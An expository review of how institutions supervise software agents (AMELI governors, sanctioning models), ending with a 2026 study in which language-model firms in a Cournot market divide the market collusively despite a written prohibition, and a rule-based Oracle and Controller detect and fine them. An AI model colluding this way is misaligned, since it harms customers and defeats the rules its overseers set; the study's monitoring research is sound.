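# How institutions supervise software agents, and whether they need a central observer

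## Supervision by an institution, and the objection to it

In computer science, an institution is a set of explicit rules and the mechanisms that put those rules into effect among the programs it covers. The idea belongs to research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs make their own decisions and affect one another, and is modelled on human institutions such as markets, courts and professional bodies. The institution behind an online auction, for instance, may control who can bid, record the bids, and fine or expel a winner who does not pay. Some researchers doubt that this kind of supervision suits decentralised systems.

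### Agents, open systems and decentralised systems

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue goals, often on behalf of a person or firm. A norm is a rule that says what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances. *Regulated MAS*, a survey chapter by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues on multi-agent systems with rules, calls the person or firm behind an agent its principal. The chapter argues that in commerce the rules bind the principal, who bears the consequences of what the agent does, much as a business owner answers for a government filing that an accountant prepared.

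A system is open when agents built by different parties may enter and leave it at will. It is decentralised when no single component holds all the information or controls all the agents. A system can have one of these properties without the other. An online marketplace may be open to any trader's agent even though every trade passes through the owner's servers. A factory's robots may all be built by one firm and still coordinate without a central controller. Peer-to-peer file-sharing networks, the usual example in this literature, are both open and decentralised, because anyone may connect a machine and each machine passes search requests on to its neighbours.

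The designer of a closed system can read and test the code of every agent in it. *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order* (Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues, 2007) observes that file-sharing networks are often close to closed, because their users download the same program from the same place. When different developers write the agents, nobody can assume that the agents behave alike. Some will be selfish and won't forward other people's searches, because forwarding uses processor time and doesn't benefit their owners. Others will be hostile or faulty.

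In *Decentralized Monitoring of Agent Communications with a Reputation Model*, Muller and Vercouter (2005) describe six agents that share the show times of two cinemas, the Méliès and the Royal. A user asks agent 1 where a film is playing, and agent 1 sends the question into the network. Agent 4 collects answers from agents 5 and 6 and passes them back. Agent 6 reports that the film plays at the Méliès at seven, but agent 4 tells agent 1 that it does not play there at all. Agent 4 may work for the Royal, or its programmer may have made a mistake. The user misses the film either way, and agent 1 cannot find out the cause because it has no access to agent 4's code.

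### Three approaches to control

In a 2013 textbook chapter on trust and reputation, Sabater-Mir and Vercouter distinguish three approaches to this problem: security, institutional control and social control. The same three appear in the summary of an earlier model, Muller and Vercouter's *L.I.A.R* (2008). For open, decentralised systems, it ranks control by the agents themselves above both cryptographic security and centralised institutions.

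Security techniques protect messages and identities. Cryptography can establish who sent a message, that nobody altered it on the way and that no outsider read it. Muller and Vercouter accept this but point out that it doesn't establish whether the content is true. Agent 4 can put a valid signature on its false answer about the Méliès. Security still supports the other approaches, because an accuser needs evidence. Muller and Vercouter's own method of catching liars assumes a messaging layer with non-repudiation, which stops an agent from denying that it sent a message others have observed.

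Under institutional control, an authority observes the agents and punishes those that break the rules. Noriega and colleagues illustrate this with trade. Nobody can prevent a seller from taking the buyer's money and shipping nothing, so the parties usually want a government agency, an industry board, or a third party they both agree on to back the contract. In electronic commerce, the marketplace tends to fill this role, as eBay does by issuing and enforcing rules. People who meet through classified advertisements are also subject to rules but have no easy way to enforce them. They can trade without a backer, though this becomes rarer as the stakes rise.

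Social control leaves the judging to the agents. Each remembers how others have treated it, hears from its acquaintances how they were treated, and refuses to deal with agents that have a bad record. The main instrument is reputation, meaning what others believe or say about an agent's past conduct. *Multi-Agent Coordination* (Boissier, 2023), a university lecture that draws on slides from the textbook chapter, classifies reputation systems by where they store reputation values. Each agent may keep its own values, based on its own experience, or a central store may hold one value that every agent can consult, as on eBay. So social control need not be decentralised, since a seller's rating on eBay consists of other traders' opinions but is stored on one company's computers.

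### Blocking a violation or responding to it

An institution can uphold its norms in two ways. Regimentation blocks forbidden actions before they take effect, which makes violations impossible. Enforcement lets agents act, then detects violations and responds with sanctions such as a fine, a lost permission, a worse reputation or exclusion. Noriega and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot and call the second method regulation, explain it with a bank. The bank's software can refuse any transaction that would overdraw an account, because the account exists inside the software. It cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because the customer and the chequebook are outside the software. The bank can only respond afterwards. Noriega and colleagues add that a constraint nobody can break is more like a law of physics than a norm. Grizard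 and colleagues describe regimentation more narrowly, as norms that a programmer writes into the agents themselves, which is impossible in an open system. But an institution can also block an action from outside the agent, as the electronic institutions of the 2000s did by routing each agent's messages through a component of their own.

### The objection in three claims

The case against institutional supervision in decentralised systems contains three claims that tend to be presented as one, and each needs its own evidence.

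1. Supervision by an institution needs a global view: one observer's knowledge of every agent's norm-relevant actions and of the order in which they happened.
2. A decentralised system cannot give any observer that view.
3. The power to sanction intrudes on the agents' autonomy, their capacity to decide for themselves what to do.

If supervision needs a global view and no observer can have one, then an institution cannot supervise a decentralised system. The charge of intrusion is a separate objection, because it would apply equally in a marketplace whose owner logs every message, where nobody lacks information. Showing how to supervise with partial knowledge therefore does not answer the charge of intrusion. Nor does an argument that fines are compatible with autonomy explain how the institution learns whom to fine.

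The objection grew out of work on social order, the question of how agents with their own goals come to behave in ways that let the whole system function. A main reference is Castelfranchi's *Formalising the informal?* (2003), whose subtitle includes "bottom-up social control". Grizard and colleagues take from it the claim that social order in decentralised systems comes from norms and from social control, in which agents in the system observe and control one another. Vercouter and Muller, at the École des Mines in Saint-Étienne, developed software along these lines, and Grizard and Stratulat joined them for the 2007 paper.

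Castelfranchi's claim, as they report it, concerns where order comes from and does not by itself exclude institutions. The argument against institutions appears in the Saint-Étienne papers. Grizard and colleagues write that "central institutions" can no longer control the agents, and their only reason is that the systems under study are decentralised. Muller and Vercouter likewise infer from decentralisation that no central institution exists to punish violators. Both arguments rely on the definition of decentralisation. Muller and Vercouter call a system decentralised when no central entity can perform a task for the whole system alone. If supervision is such a task, no central entity can supervise the whole system alone. This inference is valid, but it excludes only a single supervisor and leaves open whether several could divide the work.

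Grizard and colleagues use the words "global view" in a different context, to explain why two agents may hold different opinions of a third. The reason they give is that "there is no global view or control of the system". This is the second claim, which they state as a fact about decentralised systems. They only assume the first claim, that an institution needs such a view, when they use the adjective "central". Their own design gives reason to doubt that assumption. Authorities issue the rules, and a trusted third party installs a separate controller for each agent, which checks that agent's messages against the rules. This is an institution by the definition at the head of this section, yet no controller in it sees more than part of the traffic.

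The third claim is better supported by the text, although it combines two different ideas. Grizard and colleagues reject fines because a fine requires some means of making the agent pay, and they hold that such pressure contradicts autonomy. They add that, in practice, the agents may run on different platforms, where no single body controls them all. When they call their own system non-intrusive, however, they mean that it does not constrain an agent's internal implementation. They do not consider reading messages intrusive, since they assume that others can observe the medium through which messages travel. Muller and Vercouter (2008) use the term in the same sense, referring to the agents' "internal functioning".

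Much of the dispute will depend on what autonomy means. If it means that an agent's internal implementation is left alone, a fine is no more intrusive than a bad reputation, because a marketplace that deducts a fine from a deposit leaves the agent's code unchanged. If it means freedom from pressure, reputation needs a defence too, because Grizard and colleagues rely on the threat of exclusion to give agents a reason to comply. Noriega and colleagues instead argue that enforced rules presuppose autonomy, since such rules are meant for agents that can disobey and choose not to.

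### Four jobs that one body need not do

Supervision includes at least four jobs: making the rules, observing what agents do, judging whether an action broke a rule, and sanctioning the agent that broke it. In most countries, legislatures, courts and police divide these jobs. In a software system, too, one central body or many participants can do each job, and the choice for one job does not determine the choice for the others.

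Norms can come from an owner, an elected body or the participants' own habits. Grizard and colleagues adapt the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's distinction between rules, which an authority issues with explicit sanctions, and conventions, which rest on group members' mutual beliefs about what one ought to do. Breaking a convention brings disapproval, but nobody fixes the penalty in advance. In their file-sharing network, the duty to pass on a neighbour's search is a rule. How far a search should travel is left to convention, because agents looking for rare files benefit from searches that travel far, while those that often request common files benefit from less traffic. Tuomela associated conventions with high-trust societies and rules with low-trust, businesslike ones, which may explain why people who design systems for strangers focus more on rules.

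Muller and Vercouter separate observing from judging. An observer gathers raw data, such as messages, an evaluator turns the data into an assessment, and a gossiper passes observations or assessments on to others. Their lie detector shows why the separation is useful, since a judgment based only on an accurate observation can still be wrong. Suppose agent 1 holds two contradictory messages from agent 4. Agent 4 may have lied, or it may have changed its mind and withdrawn the earlier statement in a message that agent 1 never received. Agent 1 therefore sends copies of both messages to agent 4, which can clear itself by producing the withdrawal. Agent 1 treats agent 4 as a liar only if the contradiction remains.

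Sanctioning can be concentrated, as when a marketplace's owner closes an account, or dispersed, as when a few hundred agents each lower a private rating. According to Noriega and colleagues, a central mechanism, specialised law-enforcement agents or self-regulating peers can deal with violations. They also distinguish automatic sanctions from those that an enforcer may impose or withhold. For conventions, Grizard and colleagues propose a mixed arrangement in which a controller watches for breaches and reports them, and the agent whose convention a neighbour has broken decides how to respond. They had not finished building it in 2007.

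The demand for a global view applies to observing, and also to judging when a verdict depends on facts from several places. The charge of intrusion applies mainly to sanctioning. Neither is a reason against central rule-making, since a committee can write the rules for a network without seeing its traffic.

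## Blocking forbidden actions before they take effect

In the 2000s, researchers on electronic institutions gave software the kind of control over whole marketplaces that a bank's software has over its accounts. They required agents to do all their business by message and routed every message through the institution's software. The software checks each message and blocks any that break the rules before they reach anyone.

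*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that runs such institutions. The program, also called AMELI, is middleware, software that sits between the agents and the network that carries their messages. A designer draws up the rules in a graphical editor, ISLANDER, which saves them as a file that AMELI reads and applies. AMELI has no built-in rules about auctions or any other business. Developers can write the agents in any programming language, because an agent only has to open a communication channel and use the right message format.

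### Scenes, roles and obligations

Esteva and colleagues explain the design with a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. The design's building block is the scene, a meeting of several agents that follows a fixed protocol. The protocol is a graph whose nodes are the stages of the conversation. Each arrow between two stages carries either a message pattern or a time limit. The pattern determines which role may speak to which and leaves blanks for details such as a quantity and a price. A message that fits the pattern fills in the blanks and moves the conversation along the arrow. If a time limit runs out first, the conversation moves on without anyone having spoken.

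The designer can also attach constraints to an arrow, and these may refer to values from earlier messages. For example, after a round of bids and offers, a constraint can let buyers accept only the lowest offer. A role is a standard part, such as buyer or seller, that different agents can play. For each role, the definition of a scene sets the minimum and maximum number of agents and the stages at which they may enter or leave.

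Scenes form a network, which Esteva and colleagues call the performative structure. In the double auction, traders start in a single meeting room, where a trade manager collects their requests to buy and sell. When enough of them want to trade the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trade room. The traders move there and change role to buyer or seller. Many trade rooms can be open at once. Agents move between scenes through transitions. Some transitions let an agent choose where to go next, and others hold agents back until their partners arrive.

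Protocols determine what an agent may say now. What it must do later is the subject of a separate kind of rule, and Esteva and colleagues reserve the word "norm" for it. Their norms create obligations. In simplified form, the rule that a buyer must pay looks like this:

done(s₁, accept) ∧ ¬done(s₂, pay) → obl(pay)

If the buyer has accepted an offer in scene s₁ and has not yet paid in scene s₂, it is obliged to pay. The full notation allows the left side of a rule to include any number of messages, from any number of scenes, and conditions on the values in those messages.

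### What the institution records

To apply these rules, AMELI has to keep track of what is going on. Esteva and colleagues define the execution state of an institution as Ω = ⟨Ag, Σ, T, Obl⟩, which has four parts:

- Ag is the set of agents now taking part.
- Σ is the set of scenes now running. For each, the state holds the stage that the conversation has reached, the agents present with their roles, and the values that messages have filled in so far.
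- T covers the transitions. It lists the agents waiting in each, the scenes they have asked to join and the roles they want to play there.
- Obl is the set of obligations that nobody has yet met. Each entry names an agent, a message that it must send and the scene in which it must send it.

Ω covers every participant, every open scene and every outstanding obligation, but only as they currently stand. When a scene has ended and the agents have left, AMELI deletes the scene from Σ. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) presents a longer formal model, which adds to the state a history listing the successful messages of each scene in order. It also adds values for the whole institution, such as the average price in an auction house. A rejected message would leave no trace in this history, because only messages that move a conversation forward enter it.

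### The path of one bid

Esteva and colleagues show a run of the double auction in which a buyer called BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. AMELI gives each agent a governor, a component through which all the agent's messages pass, so BIGWire cannot address the other traders directly. It asks its governor to utter the bid in the trade room.

The governor replies at once if the request is malformed or uninterpretable. Otherwise it forwards the bid to the scene manager, the component that runs this trade room. The scene manager looks up the auction's current stage and compares the bid with the patterns on the arrows leading out of that stage. It then checks the constraints against the values in the bid and in earlier messages. A bid for zero units violates a constraint, so the scene manager rejects it. BIGWire's governor reports the failure, the other traders receive nothing, and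 the auction stays at the same stage.

If the bid had been valid, the scene manager would have moved the auction to its next stage and added the quantity and price to the record. It would then have sent the bid to the governors of the agents BIGWire had addressed, and those governors would have delivered it. BIGWire's own governor would have sent it a notice of success.

Governors handle obligations differently. Each governor runs a small rule engine with two rules for every norm. One adds the obligation when the triggering messages have occurred, for instance when a buyer accepts an offer. The other deletes it, in this example when the buyer pays. The governor tells its agent about both events, and the agent can ask at any time which obligations it still has to meet.

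### One record and many record-keepers

This method needs every interaction to pass through the institution, because a message that took another route would escape the check. It also needs an up-to-date record, since the same bid can be valid at one stage of an auction and invalid at the next. Defenders of electronic institutions acknowledge this centralization. d'Inverno and colleagues write that their architecture "centrally mediates" communication. Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues call the infrastructure "centralized" in *Modeling Agent Institutions*, a chapter that compares three frameworks.

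The institution's record of its state is single only in the logical sense that there is one true answer to what state the institution is in. Many components maintain it. An institution manager admits agents, starts new scenes and keeps a list of both. Each transition and each open scene has its own manager, and each agent has a governor. Esteva and colleagues point out that these components can run on different machines. The single record is therefore weaker support than it seems for the claim that supervision needs a global view.

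The component that blocks a bid uses very little of Ω. To reject BIGWire's bid, the scene manager needed only the protocol, stage and values of one trade room, and fifty other open trade rooms would not have changed the verdict. The governors use even less, because their rule engines work only from messages that their own agent has sent or received. A norm triggered by a conversation between two other agents would therefore never fire, even though a designer can write such a norm in the notation. The institution manager, which d'Inverno and colleagues say keeps track of the institution's state, comes closest to a global observer, but it does not rule on bids.

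Blocking requires that every message be checked before delivery, but this doesn't by itself require one component to see them all. How far the work can be split depends on the rule. Fornara and colleagues describe a buyer that negotiates several deals at once and has a single credit balance, which must fall whenever it commits to pay in any of them. Suppose the balance is 3,000 euros and the buyer bids 2,000 in each of two trade rooms at the same moment. Each scene manager, checking only its own room, would find the bid affordable. To block one of the bids, the managers need a shared balance and some way of deciding which bid came first. d'Inverno and colleagues leave the consistency of such values outside the scope of their model.

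Fornara and colleagues describe a different division of the work, in which each governor holds the rules and an updated copy of the institution's state, and admits or rejects its agent's messages itself. This moves the check closer to the agent, but the system then has to keep all the copies in agreement. If two buyers' governors had slightly outdated copies, each could let its agent accept the same last box of fish. This is presumably one reason the governors still coordinate with the scene managers.

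*A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, describes a shared store where many governors write messages concurrently and a single "institutional agent" computes the next state from them. At fixed intervals, this agent waits until no governor is writing, then removes a marker that governors need in order to write. It applies the rules to everything in the store, posts the new state and puts the marker back. Although the architecture is called distributed, one component reads the whole state at every step. AMELI depends less on any one component because each scene manager updates its own scene.

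### Where blocking stops working

An institution can block only the actions that pass through it. d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that their environment filters the actions agents attempt inside it but does not control the agents themselves. If the owners of two buyer agents agree by telephone to keep their bids low, the environment will not block the bids, because each one is valid. ANTE, a system for electronic contracts and one of the three frameworks in the chapter by Fornara and colleagues, is designed with this limit in mind. Its agents may deal with one another without the institution detecting it, and trusted third parties report payments and deliveries to the institution.

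The designers of electronic institutions try to cover outside conduct by representing it as messages. d'Inverno and colleagues give the example of correspondence chess, where posting a move is the same as making it. This works because the game doesn't depend on physical pieces. In a fish market, however, the message "delivered" is separate from the arrival of the fish, so checking the message doesn't establish that the fish arrived. Fornara and colleagues say that designers have to settle case by case how the institution's terms connect to real things, for example through the contracts a bookseller signs before trading on Amazon.

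Obligations raise a different problem, even when nothing happens outside the medium, because a filter that blocks messages cannot make an agent send one. AMELI records that a buyer owes money and reminds the buyer of it, but cannot produce the payment. In an example from García-Camino and colleagues, an agent that has agreed to buy a car for 1,200 moves to a payment scene, and a prohibition stops it from asking to leave. They also describe a strict governor that removes every forbidden message from the agent's options and, if the agent has obligations, offers only the messages that would fulfil them. The buyer can still do nothing. The governor can then wait for a set time and record a timeout, which gives the seller proof that the buyer failed to send the required message but does not get the seller paid.

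An institution can sometimes prevent agents from breaking a promise by removing the need for them to act. In the fish market that d'Inverno and colleagues model, sellers must deliver their fish before trading begins, and a winning bid automatically reduces the buyer's credit. Sellers can't fail to deliver and buyers can't fail to pay, because the market already holds the fish and controls the credit. This method works only when the market can take the goods or money in advance, so it can't guarantee work that hasn't been done yet, such as a translation due next month.

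Another limit is that some rules can't be checked against the fields of a message. The scene manager could catch BIGWire's bid because the constraint referred to the message's quantity field, but a rule that sellers must not mislead buyers doesn't refer to any field. The designer can replace it with narrower rules, such as requiring sellers to state the weight and date of the catch, but a seller can follow all of these and still mislead buyers. Agent 4's false answer about the Méliès would fit any reasonable pattern for a cinema listing. Fornara and colleagues report a milder form of this difficulty with OCeAN, another of their frameworks. Its developers changed the language they used to write norms, partly because they had trouble matching norms to agents' actions efficiently. The chapter still describes translating real actions into the terms of the norms as a problem that needs a solution.

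Finally, a block applies even when breaking the rule would do good. For example, a buyer's agent may want to point out that a seller has left a zero off a price. If the protocol has no arrow for such a message at that stage, the scene manager will reject it. Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher argue in *MANET* that blocking is less flexible than punishment because designers have to specify the rules in advance. d'Inverno and colleagues list others' arguments for norms that agents can break. One is that legal systems work this way and software may have to take over some of their functions. Another is that an agent may sometimes serve a shared goal better by violating a norm than by obeying it. The third, that autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot choose to disobey, is close to the view of Noriega and colleagues.

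They answer that the model neither requires nor excludes any particular method of enforcement, so designers can add norms that agents are able to break. They recommend electronic institutions especially where wrongdoing would do serious harm and participants want strict enforcement by a trusted third party, as in auctions, electronic markets and voting. Fornara and colleagues similarly hold that electronic markets may need full regimentation while conflict resolution may not. This division is sensible, but it amounts to accepting the criticism, because the remedy where useful violations matter is to stop blocking them and respond afterwards.

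The same system can both block forbidden actions and detect violations. García-Camino and colleagues record what an agent tries to say separately from what the institution accepts as said. A rule can discard a forbidden message, let it through, or discard it and take a tenth of the agent's credit. Fornara and colleagues describe a later version of the AMELI software in which designers can mark some norms as breakable, so the channel built to filter messages also serves to detect violations.

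### The dispute over governors

Tampitsikas and colleagues argue that the concept of a governor confuses infrastructure with agents. If everything in a system must be a communicating agent, even a simple resource such as a database needs an agent to represent it, which they say makes applications require a lot of computation. They also object that research on such systems concentrates on communication and neglects other events, and that agents cannot inspect an institution's rules before deciding whether to join.

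Tampitsikas and colleagues' claim of high overhead is plausible, since a valid bid in AMELI passes through at least three components before it reaches another trader, but they offer no measurements to support it. Esteva and colleagues claim that AMELI is scalable because it can run on several machines, but they do not measure this either. Neither group has shown how the overhead grows with the number of agents.

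The complaint about inspection is partly right. An AMELI agent can ask its governor about its obligations, the state of a scene, who is present and where it may go next, but only after it has entered. García-Camino and colleagues go further by keeping the rules themselves in the shared store, where any of the institution's components can read them. Defenders answer the complaint about communication as they do for chess, by saying that a message can stand for a physical action. How well this answer holds depends on how reliably the message is linked to the action.

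Tampitsikas and colleagues propose replacing governors with an "institutional space", a part of the agents' environment that checks events directly. In the code they present, an event that an agent attempts takes effect only if the agent has both the power and the permission to bring it about. This is still regimentation, with the check in the space instead of in a scene manager, although they say they prefer punishment to blocking so that agents remain free to break the rules. Their proposal may well take fewer resources to run, but it does not reduce what the institution has to observe, because the space receives every event that takes place in it.

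A more radical alternative, the Light Coordination Calculus of Robertson and McGinnis, removes the shared infrastructure. Agents pass the protocol and the state of the conversation to one another with each message, so nobody else has to keep the record. Robertson and McGinnis offered this as a replacement for electronic institutions. d'Inverno and colleagues reply that each approach can in principle reproduce the other, and that their own model could run peer to peer if every agent had a plug-in that did the work of a governor and, when necessary, of a scene manager or institution manager.

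Fornara and colleagues acknowledge that in 2012 the framework lacked the operations agents would need to find one another, negotiate the rules, and then start work under them. They mention a prototype under construction. An owner who controls the agent's machine may also be able to alter a plug-in that runs there, which is not a concern with a governor on the institution's machine. Decentralising the check in this way therefore makes it harder to guarantee that the check takes place.

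## Detecting, judging and punishing violations

An institution that lets agents act first has more to do afterwards than one that blocks forbidden actions. It has to find out what happened, check it against the rules, decide who is responsible, choose and apply a sanction, and later decide whether the agent has regained its standing. Researchers described this sequence in general terms in the 2010s. In January 2026, a group centred on Sapienza University of Rome published a test of an automated version, using agents that ran on large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to written prompts.

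### Four stages and who carries them out

In a paper in Cranefield and Noriega's workshop volume *Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Agent Systems* (2011), Tina Balke and Daniel Villatoro divide enforcement into four stages. In the first, detection, an observer establishes that a violation took place and who was involved. In the second, a judge decides whether the norm applied in the circumstances and what the sanction should be. In the third, an executor applies the sanction, and a controller checks that it reached the violator and had the intended effect. In the fourth, which they call assimilation, agents adjust their behaviour to what they have learned, and a legislator may change the rules.

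One agent can hold several of these roles. A buyer on eBay whose parcel never arrives is both victim and observer. In EMIL-I-A, one of the systems that Balke and Villatoro review, every agent observes, judges and punishes. In OperA, another of those systems, the parties to a contract agree on the sanctions in advance, and a trusted third party checks whether they keep the contract.

The observer may be a trading partner, a bystander or an official patrol, and doesn't have to see everything. The governance team of the virtual world Second Life, for example, could detect only the violations its members were present to see. Balke and Villatoro also consider building observation into the system itself to catch every violation, but call this unfeasible in open distributed systems. That is close to the second claim of the objection, but they do not infer that institutions cannot work there. Unlike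 a filter, which cannot block a forbidden message it misses, a patrol that misses some violations can still deter others if agents expect to be caught often enough.

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) assigns the stages to five components: a Detector, an Evaluator, an Executor, a Controller and a Legislator. The components share one store of norms and the sanctions available for each, and another of the violations agents observed and the sanctions they applied. A designer can use the second store to find rules that are never enforced. The components can all be in one place or spread across the participants.

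An example from energy trading shows the distributed version. John, Joseph and Mary, three neighbours with solar panels, go on holiday in the same month and agree to sell their spare electricity together. Their broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to sellers who supply at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours in the month, and 2 cents to those who supply less. Each neighbour promises 350. Mary's panel fails because she ignored the manufacturer's advice on servicing. If it produces nothing, the group earns 14 dollars instead of 52.50.

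John and Joseph detect the same violation but judge it differently. John has dealt with Mary before, so he treats the failure as an exception and does nothing. Joseph has no experience of her, so he finds out how others usually respond to such failures and then tells people that she is an unreliable partner. Afterwards he watches whether they stop partnering with her, and raises or lowers his rating of how useful this kind of sanction is. Each man needs to know only about this one deal and what others choose to tell him.

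Some of the earlier systems that Nardin and colleagues review apply a fixed sanction automatically. Others adjust the severity but offer only one kind of sanction. They point out that neither approach easily accommodates John's decision to waive the sanction. They classify sanctions along six dimensions. Four appear below, applied to responses from the same energy market. The other two are whether the response is a reward or a penalty, and whether an agent directs it at itself or at someone else.

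| Response | Purpose | Issuer | Effect on the target | Does the target notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator fines an energy provider 1 to 5% of its monthly profit | Punishment | Recognised authority | Direct | Yes |
| Regulator bars a broker from new contracts for up to 30 days | Incapacitation | Recognised authority | Direct | Yes |
| John and Joseph advise Mary to have her panel serviced regularly | Guidance | Peers | Direct | Yes |
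| Joseph tells others that Mary is unreliable | Punishment | Peers | Through others' later choices | Usually not |

An agent that never learns of a sanction cannot connect it with its own conduct, so Joseph's warning is less effective at improving Mary's behaviour. However, secrecy protects the punisher from retaliation.

### Who has to act after a violation

Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, distinguish sanctions by who carries them out. An active sanction, or a-sanction, is an action that the violator itself must perform. A passive sanction, or p-sanction, is an action that the rules authorise someone else to take against the violator. In their example, a Dutch auction, the price falls until a bidder accepts. If nobody has accepted after a certain time, the auctioneer must announce a lower price within a set number of seconds.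 An auctioneer that fails must pay a fine, which is the a-sanction. The p-sanctions authorise the institution's software to announce the new price itself and to lower the auctioneer's reputation.

The software records the auctioneer's duty as a commitment. The commitment's state changes to "violated" when the time limit passes, and then to "extinguished" if the auctioneer pays the fine in time or "irrecoverable" if not. The p-sanctions do not affect this state, because the auctioneer is not responsible for whether others use their authority.

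An institution can impose an a-sanction without having access to the violator's money. But the sanction is a new obligation, and the institution cannot force the violator to meet it, just as AMELI could not make a buyer pay. If the institution holds a deposit, it can collect the fine itself, which turns the a-sanction into a p-sanction.

Fornara and Colombetti also separate the authority to punish from the duty to punish. Enforcers may not bother to punish if it is optional, but if it is a duty, an enforcer that neglects it commits a violation that somebody else must punish. The designer has to end this chain somewhere and leave some violations unpunished. For violations that must not go unanswered, Fornara and Colombetti assign the sanction to the institution's software, which can only follow its specification. Owners then know before they join that certain violations will be punished, but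 the software cannot use the discretion that John used in Mary's case.

In SYNAI, an early platform, the agents that enforce the rules have rules of their own. Gâteau, in *Using a normative organisational model to specify and manage an institution*, illustrates it with a television quiz that viewers play from home through software avatars. A wrapper connects each avatar to supervisor agents, which separately manage roles, tasks, the stage of the game and the norms. Sanctions are also norms, activated by violations. For example, an avatar can answer a question when the rules forbid it, which activates a norm obliging the presenter's software assistant to change the team's score. The supervisors' own norms require them to detect and correct violations, and are written in the same language as the rules of the quiz. A designer can therefore inspect the supervisors' duties as easily as the players',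 although every action in the game still passes through the supervisors' layer.

### The governance graph

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) draws on electronic institutions, including AMELI, to govern firms run by language models. The institution starts from a manifest, a public file that nobody can change once a run has begun. The manifest sets out the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them, which together form the governance graph, as well as the evidence that leads to each move and the penalties. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. Warnings and suspensions expire after a time. A fined firm can return to Active through sustained good conduct, sometimes passing through a short-lived state called Credited.

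A program called the Oracle does the detecting. It applies fixed calculations to the firms' output, prices and market shares and does not use a language model. It looks for four patterns:

- several firms change their output in the same direction at the same time;
- the firms' outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominates a product;
- a firm concentrates on one product.

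When a pattern crosses its threshold, the Oracle opens a case that cites a rule and the evidence. A decision procedure in the manifest selects a response. The Controller, a second program, checks that the graph permits that response from the firm's current state and then applies it. The Controller cannot impose a sanction that the manifest does not contain.

The Controller records every move it makes or refuses in a log that allows additions but no changes. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, a string computed from the file's contents, so any edit to the file would produce a different string. An auditor can use the log to check whether each sanction followed the published rules, but not whether the Oracle was right about what a firm was doing.

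A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and rise with repeated violations. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. A firm that improves for two consecutive rounds earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. Before each round, every firm receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

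This institution has no counterpart to John's leniency. A firm also cannot respond to a case against it, whereas an accused agent can in Muller and Vercouter's lie detector.

### A market with two firms

The experiment uses a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. In each round, two firms can each make up to 100 units in total across two products. The price of each product is P = 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. One firm's costs are $40 a unit for the first product and $50 for the second, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

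The benchmark for competition is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. With these figures, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, both products sell for about 63 dollars, and each firm earns about 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, at 60 units, both prices rise to 70 dollars, each firm earns 1,800 dollars, and customers get fewer units. Either firm could then earn 200 dollars more in a round by secretly making 20 units of its rival's product, so the arrangement can last only if firms that meet repeatedly resist doing so.

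In earlier work that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, Lin and colleagues found that language-model firms divided this market between them without being told to and without exchanging messages. The new experiment compares three regimes:

- Ungoverned firms receive only the instruction to maximise long-run profit, with the market's rules and history.
- Constitutional firms also receive a fixed text that prohibits collusion, market division and restricting output, and warns that someone may be monitoring their decisions.
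- Institutional firms operate under the governance graph and receive its notices.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models that their makers have since superseded. Three configurations paired a model with itself and three paired different models. Each configuration played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure collusion by how firms divide production of two products. For each firm, they compute the coefficient of variation of its output across the products, CV = σ/μ, which rises as the firm specialises. For each product, they compute the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which runs from 0.5 for an equal split between two firms to 1 for a monopoly. They express both measures as a proportional excess over the Cournot–Nash level and combine them into a tier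 from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A competing firm puts about 64 per cent of its output into its cheaper product. Under the published thresholds, a run is rated as moderate collusion on specialisation alone when this share exceeds 67 per cent, strong above 74 per cent and severe above 84 per cent.

### What happened in the runs

| Regime | Mean tier | Strong or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
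| Ungoverned | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Constitutional | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Institutional | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The mean tier was lower under the institution than under either alternative in all six configurations. The paper treats each configuration as one observation and reports p = 0.031, the smallest value its test can give with six pairs. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. With it, the mean tier fell in four configurations and rose in two, including from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played against itself.

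Publishing the penalties was not enough to make the firms comply. The Controller acted against a firm in 81 of the 90 institutional runs, first doing so around round five on average. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and granted 30 credits. It suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 further requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Those refusals were probably fortunate, because suspending one firm in a two-firm market gives the other a monopoly, which is worse for customers than the market division being punished.

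A firm earning 1,800 dollars would lose 630 dollars to even the lowest fine, more than the 356 dollars it gains in a round by dividing the market, although deterrence also depends on how often it is fined. So the fines could plausibly have changed the firms' behaviour. The comparison can't establish this, because the institutional firms also received new notices every round, with their current status and advice to diversify across products, while the constitutional firms read the same fixed text each time. A fourth regime with notices but no fines would have separated the effect of punishment from that of repeated, specific feedback.

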